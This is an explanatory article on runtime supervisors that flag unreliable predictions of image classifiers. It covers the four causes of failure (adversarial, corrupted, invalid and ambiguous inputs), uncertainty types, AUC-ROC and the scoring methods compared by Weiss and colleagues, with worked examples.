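# Which runtime supervisors detect adversarial, corrupted, invalid and ambiguous inputs to a classifier

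## What does a runtime supervisor do, and what kinds of input make a classifier fail?

A runtime supervisor is software that monitors a neural network in use and raises an alarm when a prediction looks unreliable. Engineers add supervisors because even a well-tested network makes some errors, and in a car or a hospital a single error can do serious harm. Supervisors are also called safety monitors, misbehaviour predictors and input validators. Much of the research concerns classifiers, networks that assign each input to one class from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9.

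Classifiers fail for different reasons. A photograph may be corrupted, for example by fog, or adversarial, meaning that someone has tampered with it. It may be invalid because it shows an object that belongs to none of the classifier's classes. It may also be ambiguous, which means it is an ordinary photograph that doesn't contain enough information to determine the class. A supervisor that reliably catches one type may miss another completely. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) define these four types and report what was, to their knowledge, the first comparison of supervisors on all of them.

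### The classifier and its supervisor

Given an input *x*, a classifier with *C* classes outputs *C* positive numbers that add up to one and predicts the class with the largest number. A final step called the softmax produces these numbers by exponentiating each class's raw score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse become class probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

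The 0.67 is sometimes a fair estimate of the chance that the picture shows a cat, but the softmax only rescales numbers and doesn't guarantee that they match how often the network is right. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) warn in their survey, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, that raw softmax outputs are often overconfident. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) show two photographs that an image classifier got wrong, one labelled "typewriter keyboard" with a probability of 83% and the other "stone wall" with 88%. The probabilities also always add up to one, so a cat-dog-horse classifier can't output "none of these" and spreads its full probability over cat, dog and horse even when the picture shows a teapot.

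A supervisor adds a score, a threshold and a fallback action to a classifier. The score is a single number for each input, and Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, require it to rise with the likelihood that the prediction is wrong. Some supervisors compute the score from the class probabilities, while others measure how far the input, or the network's internal response to it, is from the training data. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system discards the prediction and runs the fallback. For example, a self-driving car might switch on its warning lights and slowly stop, a diagnostic system might hand the case to a doctor, and a customer-facing service might ask the user for more information.

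Setting the threshold means trading missed detections against false alarms. A supervisor that raises an alarm at every input misses nothing but is useless. Choosing a safe fallback can be even harder. Ferreira and colleagues point out that handing control to a human driver is dangerous when the situation calls for a fast reaction, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway. A false alarm can therefore create a risk of its own.

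### Two kinds of uncertainty

Most of the literature sorts uncertainty about a prediction into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for dice) remains however good the model is, because the input does not determine the class. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give each answer a 50% chance in both cases, but only the uncertainty about the word is epistemic, because a dictionary can resolve it (the word means head).

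For a classifier, the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on P(c | x), the true probability that input *x* belongs to class *c*. This probability is a property of the task, not a classifier's output. If it is spread over several classes, *x* has aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of P itself. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds, explains that someone who knew P(c | x) exactly would have no epistemic uncertainty about *x*, even if several classes had a non-zero probability.

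The causes of failure are hard for a supervisor to tell apart, in large part because unrelated causes can produce identical outputs. If a handwritten digit is equally likely to be a 1 or a 4, a perfect classifier outputs 0.5 for each, and more training could not improve that output. A mediocre classifier might give the same output for a clear 4 because its training data lacked that style of handwriting.

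More or better training data can reduce epistemic uncertainty. Weiss and Tonella note that reducing aleatoric uncertainty in practice requires inputs that carry more of the relevant information, such as a second photograph from another angle.

### Four causes of failure

The baseline is a nominal input, an ordinary, clear input like those that make up the training data. Adversarial, corrupted, invalid and ambiguous inputs can each make a classifier fail.

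An ambiguous input is one for which P(c | x) is above zero for more than one class. Weiss and colleagues call this "true ambiguity" to stress that it belongs to the data and holds for every model. For example, if a handwritten digit could be a 1 or a 4, even a perfect reader could not say which one the writer meant. The definition sets no minimum probability, so it also covers an image that is a 4 with probability 0.99 and a 1 with probability 0.01, although hardly anyone would worry about that case. Ambiguity also tends to concentrate in particular pairs of classes. A distant vehicle could easily be a pick-up or an SUV, but it is hard to imagine one that could be an SUV or a bicycle.

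A corrupted input is a nominal input that has been degraded by noise, blur, weather or something similar, but whose correct label is meant to stay the same. The standard example is a street scene in thick fog, which someone who knows what the scene contains would label the same way as a clear picture of it. The camera can also cause the damage, for instance through faulty pixels.

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a given model misclassifies it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman reproduce a scathing film review that a text classifier correctly marked as negative. When only "this sorry movie" was changed to "that sorry movie", the classifier marked the review as positive. Attacks can also be physical, such as black lines painted on a road so that a car's vision system mistakes them for lane markings. An attacker typically tailors the change to one model,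 whereas fog degrades a picture whichever classifier processes it.

An invalid input belongs to none of the classifier's classes, so P(c | x) is zero for all of them. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a vision system whose training set, a collection of street scenes called Cityscapes, has no class for dogs. Every answer available to the system is wrong. (Usage varies here. Some authors call an input invalid when it is merely far from the training data, even if it clearly belongs to one of the classes.)

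The usual view treats corrupted, adversarial and invalid inputs as out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning of a kind poorly represented in the training data. It therefore assigns them to epistemic uncertainty, and ambiguous inputs to aleatoric uncertainty. A corrupted input still has a clear label, and a classifier trained on plenty of foggy pictures would do better in fog. An adversarial input differs only slightly from the original and has the same right answer, so on this view the fault must lie in the model. *Relationship between Uncertainty in DNNs and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) accordingly links attacks to epistemic uncertainty in particular. The view fits invalid inputs less well, because no amount of training can produce a right answer that is not among the classifier's labels. At best, training could help a system recognise that the input doesn't belong.

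OOD inputs also include cases outside these three groups. An overturned truck is a valid member of the class "truck", and a picture of it may be sharp and unaltered, but few training sets contain one. Weiss and Tonella mention a self-driving car that crashed because it failed to recognise an overturned truck.

Researchers dispute whether the two-way scheme is sound. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, list seven schools of thought with conflicting principles on what the two terms mean. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty can stay high however much training data is added. The assignment is still useful as a rough prediction that a supervisor's score that responds to unfamiliar inputs may not respond to familiar but ambiguous ones.

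### What ambiguity is not

People use "ambiguous" loosely, and three other situations often get the same name.

A wrong label does not make an input ambiguous. If a clear image x of a 7 is recorded in a dataset as a 1 by clerical error, P(1 | x) is still zero.

Invalid inputs, such as a meaningless scribble, can also make a classifier fail. A scribble belongs to none of the classes, whereas an ambiguous image belongs to several with some probability. The scribble is therefore not ambiguous under this definition, even if it looks like it could be anything. The two kinds can be hard to tell apart in practice. Weiss and colleagues generated an image meant to lie between a 1 and a 4, but neither digit is clearly visible, and they acknowledge that some people might see it as invalid.

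The confusion that matters most for supervisors involves the decision boundary, the border in input space where a classifier's prediction changes from one class to another. Near it, the top two class probabilities are almost equal. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, call this kind of closeness between the predicted class and its strongest competitor "decision ambiguity". But the boundary is specific to one model, so retraining the network moves it without changing P(c | x).

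Valid inputs can be pictured as a map, with clear 1s on the left, clear 4s on the right and a strip of truly ambiguous digits in between. A good classifier's boundary runs down the middle of the strip. If a poorly trained classifier's boundary lies too far to the right, in the region of clear 4s, the classifier labels the clear 4s between the strip and the boundary as 1s. Adding those 4s to the training set will improve the classifier, but adding digits from inside the strip may not, because they have no single correct label.

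On the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a classifier's uncertainty is weak evidence that a digit is ambiguous. Weiss and colleagues ran an off-the-shelf classifier on these images and took the 300 for which the class probabilities were most evenly spread. They inspected the 300 by hand and found only 18 that they considered potentially ambiguous. The other 282 included invalid images and clear digits that the classifier was unsure about. The selection was subjective, so 18 is a rough figure, but another reviewer would be unlikely to judge most of the 300 ambiguous.

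### Why the cause matters: a cancer scan

The cause of an alarm matters because different causes call for different responses. Weiss and colleagues illustrate this with a system that examines ultrasound images to determine whether a patient has a certain type of cancer.

In one case, the image shows an implant. Few training images contained implants, so the input is out-of-distribution (OOD), and the network may mistake the implant for something relevant to the diagnosis. It makes sense to ask a human expert to label the image, because an implant does not confuse the expert and the label is therefore more reliable than the network's. Developers can also add the newly labelled image to the training data.

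Another patient's image is of a familiar kind but doesn't contain enough information to decide whether there is a cancer, which is called true ambiguity. Here the system can usefully report a probability, and the patient can use it to decide whether to have further tests or treatment. The paper describes this case as particularly realistic, because such medical decisions typically rest on probabilities. It also cites a warning, made as early as 2000, about ambiguous cases in a cancer detection dataset.

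Finally, the system might receive an image that is not an ultrasound scan. It should then raise an alert and give no prediction, not even a probabilistic one.

Each kind of input needs a different response. A probability of 60% for the patient with the implant would be worthless, because such probabilities are reliable only when the input resembles the training data. Asking an expert to classify the ambiguous scan would accomplish little, since by definition even a perfect expert could not be certain from that image, though the expert might well order another one. The ambiguous scan would also make poor training data. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments in which labelling examples with high epistemic uncertainty improved a model more than labelling random ones, while adding examples with high aleatoric uncertainty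 did not help.

Telling the causes apart is harder than raising an alarm, though. A supervisor with a single score can at best raise an alarm, so the more basic question is which inputs it flags.

### Measuring detection with AUC-ROC

Researchers compare supervisors using a measure that doesn't depend on the chosen threshold, most commonly the AUC-ROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen problem input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen nominal one. Perfect separation gives 1, and random scores give 0.5.

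Suppose a supervisor gives four nominal images scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and three foggy images scores of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8. There are 12 ways to pair a foggy image with a nominal one. The foggy image with 0.4 scores higher than three of the nominal images, and the other two foggy images score higher than all four. The foggy image therefore has the higher score in 11 of 12 pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.92. (A tie would count as half.) The same 0.92 is the area under the curve that plots, for every threshold, the share of foggy images caught against the share of nominal images wrongly flagged.

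A high AUC-ROC does not guarantee a usable supervisor. Suppose one input in a thousand is a problem, and a supervisor's threshold catches 90% of problem inputs but wrongly flags 5% of nominal ones. Out of 10,000 inputs, the supervisor will catch 9 of the 10 problem inputs and raise about 500 false alarms. The AUC-ROC does not reflect this because it ignores how rare problem inputs are. Two supervisors with the same AUC-ROC can also catch different shares of problem inputs at the low false-alarm rates that matter in practice. *Four overlooked errors in ROC analysis* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends looking at the relevant part of the curve when two curves cross.

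An AUC-ROC below 0.5 is worse than chance. The score still carries information, but in the wrong direction, because problem images tend to get lower scores than nominal ones. Suppose the same supervisor gives three ambiguous images scores of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.4. The ambiguous image now has the higher score in only 4 of 12 pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 0.33. For a medical test, He and colleagues treat such a value as a mistake that is easily fixed by reversing the direction of the test. Reversing this supervisor would raise its AUC-ROC on ambiguous images to 0.67, but it would also lower the value for foggy images from 0.92 to 0.08.

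This happens with real supervisors too. Weiss and colleagues tested one that measures how unusual the network's internal response to an input is. It reached 0.98 on invalid inputs to a digit classifier and 0.31 on ambiguous digits. Reversing its score would give 0.69 on the ambiguous digits and 0.02 on the invalid inputs.

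## How do the main supervisors compute their scores?

MDSA, the supervisor that did so well on invalid inputs and so badly on ambiguous digits, is one of 16 that Weiss and colleagues compared. Four of the 16 compute their score from the class probabilities of a single prediction. Seven repeat the prediction with slightly different networks and combine the results, and the other five use the network's internal activations or the input itself. Software testers developed several of these scores to choose which unlabelled test inputs to label first, but a score that ranks likely errors highly can also be used to raise alarms at runtime.

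Most of the 16 supervisors compute either softmax scores, which are based on the class probabilities, or unfamiliarity scores, which are based on the input's distance to the training data. In theory, softmax scores should detect ambiguous inputs, because a well-trained classifier spreads its probability over all the classes that such an input might belong to. Unfamiliarity scores should detect corrupted, adversarial and invalid inputs.

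### Softmax scores from a single prediction

Let p(c) be the probability that the classifier outputs for class c, which may differ from the true probability P(c | x). The simplest score, maximum softmax, is one minus the largest of these probabilities:

1 − max p(c)

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the largest probability as a baseline for later methods. They also showed that it can be misleading on its own, since it averaged 91% when they fed random noise to a digit classifier. It still separated noise from digits with an AUC-ROC of 0.90, because real digits tended to get even higher probabilities. A supervisor only has to rank problem inputs above nominal ones, so it can work even if all the probabilities are far too high.

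The prediction-confidence score (PCS) uses the gap between the largest probability, p₁, and the second largest, p₂. A small gap is a warning sign, so the supervisor subtracts it from one:

1 − (p₁ − p₂)

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2020) introduced PCS in *Towards Characterizing Adversarial Defects of Deep Learning Software* after noticing that adversarial inputs often leave two classes with similar probabilities. When the gap between them is small, a little noise could change the prediction.

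DeepGini takes all the classes into account:

1 − Σ p(c)²

DeepGini is the probability that two independent random draws from the classifier's predicted probabilities give different classes. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the draws match with a probability of 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so DeepGini is 0.18. For an even split between two classes, it is 0.5. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019) designed the score in *DeepGini* to order test inputs.

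Softmax entropy is the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory:

−Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Entropy, measured in bits, is 0 if one class has all the probability, 1 for an even split between two classes and about 3.3 for an even split among ten. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that entropy is nearly equivalent to DeepGini. They preferred DeepGini because squares are simpler to compute than logarithms and the idea of two random draws doesn't require information theory.

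The four scores can still rank the same predictions differently. Here they are for three possible outputs of a three-class classifier:

| Class probabilities | Maximum softmax | PCS | DeepGini | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.185 | 0.57 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 1.00 |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 1.50 |

All four scores are lowest for the output with a clear winner. Maximum softmax gives the other two outputs the same score. PCS is higher for the tie between two classes, while DeepGini and entropy are higher when the probability is spread over all three.

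The four scores cannot disagree in this way when there are only two classes, because the larger probability determines the smaller one and every score falls as the larger one rises. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, used the scores to order film reviews that a classifier had labelled positive or negative. All four were equally good at placing the classifier's errors early in the order. On three image datasets with ten classes each, they differed by less than 1.5 percentage points, so the choice among them matters little in practice.

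All four need only the classifier's output, so an engineer can apply them without the training data or access to the network's inner layers. Their shared weakness is that all four scores are low when an unfamiliar input gets a high probability for one class.

### Repeating the prediction

When a classifier's output is evenly split, comparing it with the outputs of other networks trained on the same data can show whether the split comes from the input or the network. Shared training data tends to make the networks' outputs similar for familiar inputs, but they may differ on inputs unlike any in the training set. Supervisors commonly get the extra predictions in one of two ways.

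Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) gets several sets of probabilities for the same input from a single trained network. During training, dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, which helps keep the network from fitting the training data too closely. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training, but MC dropout leaves it on, so each pass of the input uses a different random part of the network and produces slightly different probabilities.

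*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015) gave this procedure a mathematical justification. In Bayesian statistics, the training data makes some settings of a network's weights more plausible than others, and the ideal prediction is an average over all settings, weighted by plausibility. That average is impractical to compute for a large network, but the paper argues that averaging over random dropout passes approximates it.

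Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, who proposed deep ensembles as an alternative in 2017, dispute the justification. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2021) relays their objection that the plausibility of a set of weights has to depend on the training data, but developers often fix the dropout rate without consulting the data. They argue that it is then more natural to regard the passes as a collection of different networks.

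A deep ensemble is a set of networks that developers train separately on the same data, each from different random starting weights. They run every input through all of the networks. Weiss and colleagues used 20. Ensembles are still in use. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package that can turn an existing model into an ensemble. In its benchmark, a deep ensemble clearly beat a single network at detecting images very different from the training data.

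Both methods produce a list of predictions for each input, and a supervisor has to reduce the list to one number. There are four common ways to do it.

The variation ratio is the share of predictions that differ from the most common one. If 150 of 200 dropout passes predict a 4 and 50 predict a 9, the variation ratio is 0.25. It ignores how large the probabilities are. If every pass gives 0.51 to the 4 and 0.49 to the 9, the variation ratio is 0, even though each output is almost an even split. (Zhang and colleagues also define a version that counts the passes whose prediction differs from that of the intact network.)

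Mean softmax averages each class's probability over all the predictions and subtracts the largest average from one. Predictive entropy is the entropy of the same averages. Because these are maximum softmax and entropy applied to averaged probabilities, they too should detect ambiguous inputs. They should also respond to unfamiliar inputs on which the networks disagree, because averaging conflicting predictions spreads the probability across the classes.

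Mutual information measures only the disagreement. It is supposed to detect epistemic uncertainty and ignore ambiguity.

Weiss and colleagues applied all four measures to MC dropout and all except the variation ratio to their ensemble, which makes seven supervisors.

### Dividing entropy into two parts

Mutual information comes from a formula that splits an ensemble's uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Shaker and Hüllermeier credit this use of the formula to Depeweg and colleagues (2018). The formula also applies to dropout passes, with each pass counted as a member of the ensemble.

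Suppose an ensemble has M members and member m outputs the probabilities pₘ(c). Their average is

q(c) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(c)

If we pick a member at random and draw a class from its probabilities, without knowing which member we picked, we should expect class c with probability q(c). The entropy of these averaged probabilities, H(q), measures the total uncertainty about the class.

A player who does know the member faces only that member's entropy, H(pₘ). Averaged over all members, this is the uncertainty that remains when there is no doubt about which model to use, so it serves as the measure of aleatoric uncertainty. The difference between the two players' uncertainty is the mutual information, I, between the member and the class. It is the number of bits that knowing the member is worth on average, and it serves as the measure of epistemic uncertainty:

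H(q) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + I

The link between I and disagreement becomes visible when both entropies are written out. The total entropy is −Σ q(c) log₂ q(c). Because q(c) is the average of the members' probabilities, the factor in front of the logarithm can be replaced by that average. Subtracting the mean member entropy then leaves

I = (1/M) Σ pₘ(c) log₂ [pₘ(c) / q(c)]

where the sum runs over all members and all classes. Each term compares a member's probability with the average. If all members agree, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0 and so is I. Any disagreement makes I positive. (Shaker and Hüllermeier give a more general version that weights each member by how plausible the training data makes it. Equal weights give the formula above.)

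Here is the calculation for two members and two classes:

| Outputs of the two members | Average | Total entropy | Mean member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.95) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| (0.95, 0.05) and (0.95, 0.05) | (0.95, 0.05) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

If both members split their prediction evenly between a 1 and a 4, the total is 1 bit and all of it counts as aleatoric. A well-trained ensemble should produce this result for a digit that is equally likely to be either. If one member gives 0.95 to the 1 and the other gives 0.95 to the 4, the average is still an even split, so the total is still 1 bit. But each member's entropy is 0.29 bits, so the remaining 0.71 bits count as epistemic.

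Scores that use only the average probabilities are the same for these two cases, while mutual information separates them completely. In both cases, the largest mean probability and the DeepGini of the averages are 0.5, and the predictive entropy is 1 bit.

Mutual information detects an unfamiliar input only if the members respond to it differently. If both give 0.95 to the same class, as in the last row, mutual information is 0 whether the input is a clear 1 or a photograph of a shoe. Networks with the same design and training data may well make the same mistake.

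A single network's mutual information is always 0 because there are no other members whose predictions could differ from its own. Shaker and Hüllermeier describe such a model as pretending to be fully certain about itself. Even with many members, the split is open to criticism. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) cites work showing that these entropy measures lack some expected properties.

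### Dissector: a prediction from every layer

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations. Dissector checks whether the activations in the earlier layers support the final prediction.

To use Dissector, developers train the classifier and then train a small submodel for each layer, which predicts the class directly from that layer's activations. At runtime, Dissector calculates how strongly each submodel's output supports the class that the full network predicted, and takes a weighted average of these support values. Suppose the network predicts a 4, the support values in three layers are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and their weights are 1, 2 and 3. The weighted average is (0.2 + 1.0 + 2.7) / 6 = 0.65. Because a high value means a trustworthy prediction, a supervisor would use 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 as its score.

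Dissector needs labelled training data and access to the inner layers. It should detect ambiguous inputs, since its submodels also output class probabilities, which should be split between classes when the input is ambiguous. It might also detect an adversarial input that changes the final prediction but leaves the earlier layers' activations indicating the original class. Weiss and colleagues group it with the supervisors that rely indirectly on softmax probabilities, although it also uses information that isn't in the final output.

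### Surprise adequacy: distance from the training activations

In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) proposed measuring how unusual a network's internal response to an input is. They call the list of activations that an input produces its activation trace, which engineers usually record in one chosen layer. A trace is "surprising" if it is unlike the traces of the training inputs.

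For a classifier, it makes sense to compare an input's trace only with the traces of training inputs in the predicted class, because an adversarial 4 that the network classifies as a 9 may have a trace that is ordinary among all digits but unusual among 9s. An ambiguous digit of a kind seen in training should have a familiar trace, so surprise scores will probably miss it.

Likelihood-based surprise adequacy (LSA) estimates how densely the training traces are packed around the new one. It uses kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on each training trace and averages the heights of all the curves at the new trace. If f(x) is this estimated density, then

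LSA(x) = −log f(x)

and a low density means a high surprise. Suppose the chosen layer has a single neuron, three training inputs produced activations of 1, 2 and 3, and each bell curve has a standard deviation of 1. A new input with an activation of 2 has a density of about 0.29 and an LSA of 1.2 (using natural logarithms). An input with an activation of 6 has a density of about 0.0015 and an LSA of 6.5.

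LSA has practical drawbacks because its calculation uses every training trace in the class and becomes numerically unstable when there are many neurons. Weiss and Tonella reduced the instability by letting users select only the neurons whose activations vary most. In the rare cases where the density estimate still fails, their software returns a surprise of 0.

Mahalanobis-distance-based surprise adequacy (MDSA) replaces the individual traces with a summary. Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, developed it with the carmaker Hyundai for a network that assigns a class to each pixel of a road scene. One of their training sets had 16,549 images of 512 by 336 pixels, almost 3 billion pixels in total, so comparing every new pixel with all the training pixels of its class would take far too long.

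MDSA instead stores the mean trace of each class, μ, and a covariance matrix, S, which records how much each neuron's activation varies and which neurons tend to rise and fall together. For a new trace a, the score is

MDSA = √[(a − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (a − μ)]

With one neuron, MDSA is the number of standard deviations between the activation and the mean. With more neurons, it also accounts for unusual combinations of activations. For example, if two neurons each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9, they usually rise together. The traces (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but MDSA is about 1.0 for (1, 1), which fits the usual pattern, and about 4.5 for (1, −1), which doesn't.

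The summary works best if each class forms a single cloud of traces. If 7s with a crossbar and 7s without one form two separate clouds, their mean lies in the gap between them, and a strange input whose trace falls there would appear unsurprising. LSA should handle this case better because it keeps every trace. Weiss and Tonella also tested a variant of MDSA that first clusters the traces, but on all four of their datasets it was worse at ranking errors than the version with one summary per class.

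Distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) is a ratio of two distances. First, it finds the training trace nearest to the new one among those in the predicted class. The distance between them is the numerator. Starting from that training trace, it then finds the nearest training trace in any other class, and this distance is the denominator:

DSA = (distance from the new trace to its nearest neighbour in the predicted class) / (distance from that neighbour to the nearest trace in another class)

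Suppose a layer has two neurons, so each trace is a point on a plane. The training traces for 4s are at (0, 0) and (−2, 0), and those for 1s are at (10, 0) and (12, 0). The network classifies a new image as a 4, and its trace is (3, 4). The nearest 4 is at (0, 0), which is √(3² + 4²) = 5 away. The 1 nearest to that 4 is 10 away from it, so DSA is 5/10 = 0.5. A more typical 4 with a trace of (0, 1) has a DSA of 1/10 = 0.1. A picture of a shoe that the network also classifies as a 4, with a trace of (0, 30), has a DSA of 30/10 = 3.

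The denominator scales the distance relative to the gap between classes, since a distance of 5 is small if the classes are 100 apart and large if they are 2 apart. Kim, Feldt and Yoo also wanted inputs near the border between classes to count as more surprising, so DSA reflects both unfamiliarity and closeness to that border.

This makes it hard to predict what DSA will do with ambiguous inputs. A digit halfway between the 4s and the 1s, with a trace of (5, 0), has a DSA of 0.5 if the network classifies it as a 4. Suppose we add two ambiguous digits to the training set, one at (4, 0) that the network classifies as a 4 and one at (6, 0) that it classifies as a 1. The original digit is now much more familiar, because its nearest neighbour is at a distance of 1 instead of 5. But its DSA is still 0.5, because the denominator has also shrunk, from 10 to 2. LSA and MDSA have no such denominator,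 so the theoretical argument that they will miss familiar ambiguous inputs is simpler.

All three scores depend on which layer the traces come from. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, cite a case where the best layer gave an AUC-ROC of 0.99 and another layer in the same network gave 0.82. The scores also depend on randomness in training. When they trained the same digit classifier 100 times, the AUC-ROC of LSA on adversarial inputs varied from 0.88 to 0.96.

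### Autoencoders: measuring reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the input from that list. It is trained to reconstruct the training images accurately. The list is too short to hold every detail of every possible image, so the autoencoder relies on patterns that the training images share, and it may reconstruct images that lack those patterns less accurately.

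The supervisor's score is the reconstruction error, for example the average squared difference between the original pixels and the reconstructed ones. If a familiar four-pixel image (0, 1, 1, 0) is reconstructed as (0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1), each pixel is off by 0.1, so the error is 0.01. If an unfamiliar image (1, 0, 1, 0) is reconstructed as (0.5, 0.5, 0.9, 0.1), the error is 0.13.

Weiss and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, which adds randomness to the compressed list, because Stocco and colleagues had found that it worked well for supervising self-driving cars. The autoencoder should detect invalid and corrupted inputs that look unlike the training images. Ambiguous digits should be easy to reconstruct if the training set contains similar ones. It is harder to predict whether the autoencoder will detect adversarial inputs, because the changes to their pixels may be too small to affect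 the reconstruction error much.

An autoencoder needs the training inputs but not their labels, and it never uses the classifier. Developers can therefore retrain the classifier on the same data without replacing the supervisor. But the autoencoder can't take account of what the classifier has learned. It might perfectly reconstruct an image that the classifier gets wrong, or raise an alarm over an odd background that doesn't affect the prediction.

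### What the scores cost

The table compares what each supervisor needs and how much work it does at runtime. The times are from Weiss and Tonella, who measured how long it took to score and order a full MNIST test set. They didn't time ensembles, Dissector or autoencoders.

| Supervisor | Needs besides the classifier | Work for each input | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax, PCS, DeepGini, entropy | nothing | one prediction | 1 s |
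| MC dropout | dropout layers in the classifier | many predictions (here 200) | 221 s |
| Deep ensemble | several more trained networks | one prediction per network | – |
| Dissector | a trained submodel for each layer | one prediction plus the submodels | – |
| MDSA | a mean and covariance matrix per class | one prediction and one distance | 60 s |
| LSA | stored training traces | one prediction and a comparison with each trace in the class | 152 s |
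| DSA | stored training traces | one prediction and a search through the traces | 1,060 s |
| Autoencoder | a trained autoencoder | one prediction and one reconstruction | – |

The softmax scores take almost no extra computation, since the classifier computes the probabilities anyway. MC dropout needs no extra training but multiplies the computation at runtime. As *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* points out, the passes can run at the same time, so with enough hardware the user needn't wait longer. Fewer passes may be enough. In *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025), a study of classifiers with two classes, using 50 or 500 passes instead of 200 made no significant difference. An ensemble of 20 networks needs 20 times the training, storage and computation of one network.

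For the surprise scores, the size of the training set matters more than the times in the table, because the work that LSA and DSA do for each input grows with the number of training traces. MDSA's work per input stays the same once the mean and covariance matrix have been computed. Weiss and Tonella calculate that DSA could need 98 gigabytes of memory in the worst case to process MNIST inputs in batches of 32 on eight parallel threads.

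Measured times depend heavily on the software and hardware. In the 2021 study by Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella, an optimised version of DSA took 4 seconds for 10,000 MNIST images on a desktop computer, compared with 12 seconds for LSA, excluding one-off preparation. The original DSA software took more than two minutes on the same machine.

Developers can also speed up DSA by keeping only some of the training traces. In the same study, keeping a random third of them lowered the AUC-ROC for detecting adversarial digits by less than 1%. Weiss and colleagues therefore used 30% of the training data for DSA when they compared the 16 supervisors.

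## How can each cause of failure be tested separately?

To find out which causes of failure a supervisor detects, researchers need a separate test set for each cause. Weiss and colleagues built four such sets for each of two tasks, classifying the handwritten digits in MNIST and classifying the small greyscale pictures in Fashion-MNIST, which show ten types of fashion item, such as bags and ankle boots. Corrupted, adversarial and invalid images were easy to get, but the team had to develop a generator, AmbiGuess, for the ambiguous ones. Their findings about ambiguity therefore depend on how good its images are.

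### Corrupted, adversarial and invalid images

The corrupted digits come from *MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019), a benchmark that applies 15 kinds of corruption to the MNIST test images. Some imitate camera faults such as noise and motion blur, some imitate fog or spatter, and others shift, rotate or resize the digit. Mu and Gilmer chose the 15 from a pool of 31, looking for corruptions that were realistic and caused different kinds of error. They made the corruptions severe enough that networks made more mistakes, but checked by eye that people could still read the digits.

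Some corruptions do far more harm than others. A simple network that got 99.2% of the clean digits right averaged 91.2% on MNIST-C, with 98% on digits with shot noise (random speckles) but only 56% on shifted digits. The network therefore still classifies most of the corrupted images correctly. A supervisor that gives those images low scores gets a lower AUC-ROC, because the measure counts every corrupted image as a problem input.

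Mu and Gilmer's results also support the usual view that the uncertainty caused by corruption is epistemic. When they trained the network further on one corruption, its accuracy on that corruption rose to 99.2% on average, so the damaged images still contained enough information to classify them. Training on the 30 other corruptions helped much less, raising the average from 91.2% to 92.6%. For Fashion-MNIST, Weiss and colleagues used a corrupted version that Weiss and Tonella had made for their study of test ordering.

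The adversarial images came from four standard attacks: the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method, projected gradient descent and DeepFool. The study has no adversarial results for ensembles because these attacks target a single network and an ensemble combines several.

Invalid images took the least work to create. Weiss and colleagues gave pictures of clothes to the digit classifiers and pictures of digits to the fashion classifiers. A boot looks nothing like a digit, so these invalid images are probably easy to detect. A handwritten letter would be just as invalid for a digit classifier but much harder to detect.

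### Why ambiguous images had to be generated

The MNIST test set contains too few ambiguous digits to test a supervisor. Weiss and colleagues found only 18 candidates among the 300 images with the highest softmax entropy. Even a much larger set collected this way would be a poor test, because its images would all have been chosen for high softmax entropy. Softmax scores would appear to detect ambiguity well even if they missed most ambiguous images.

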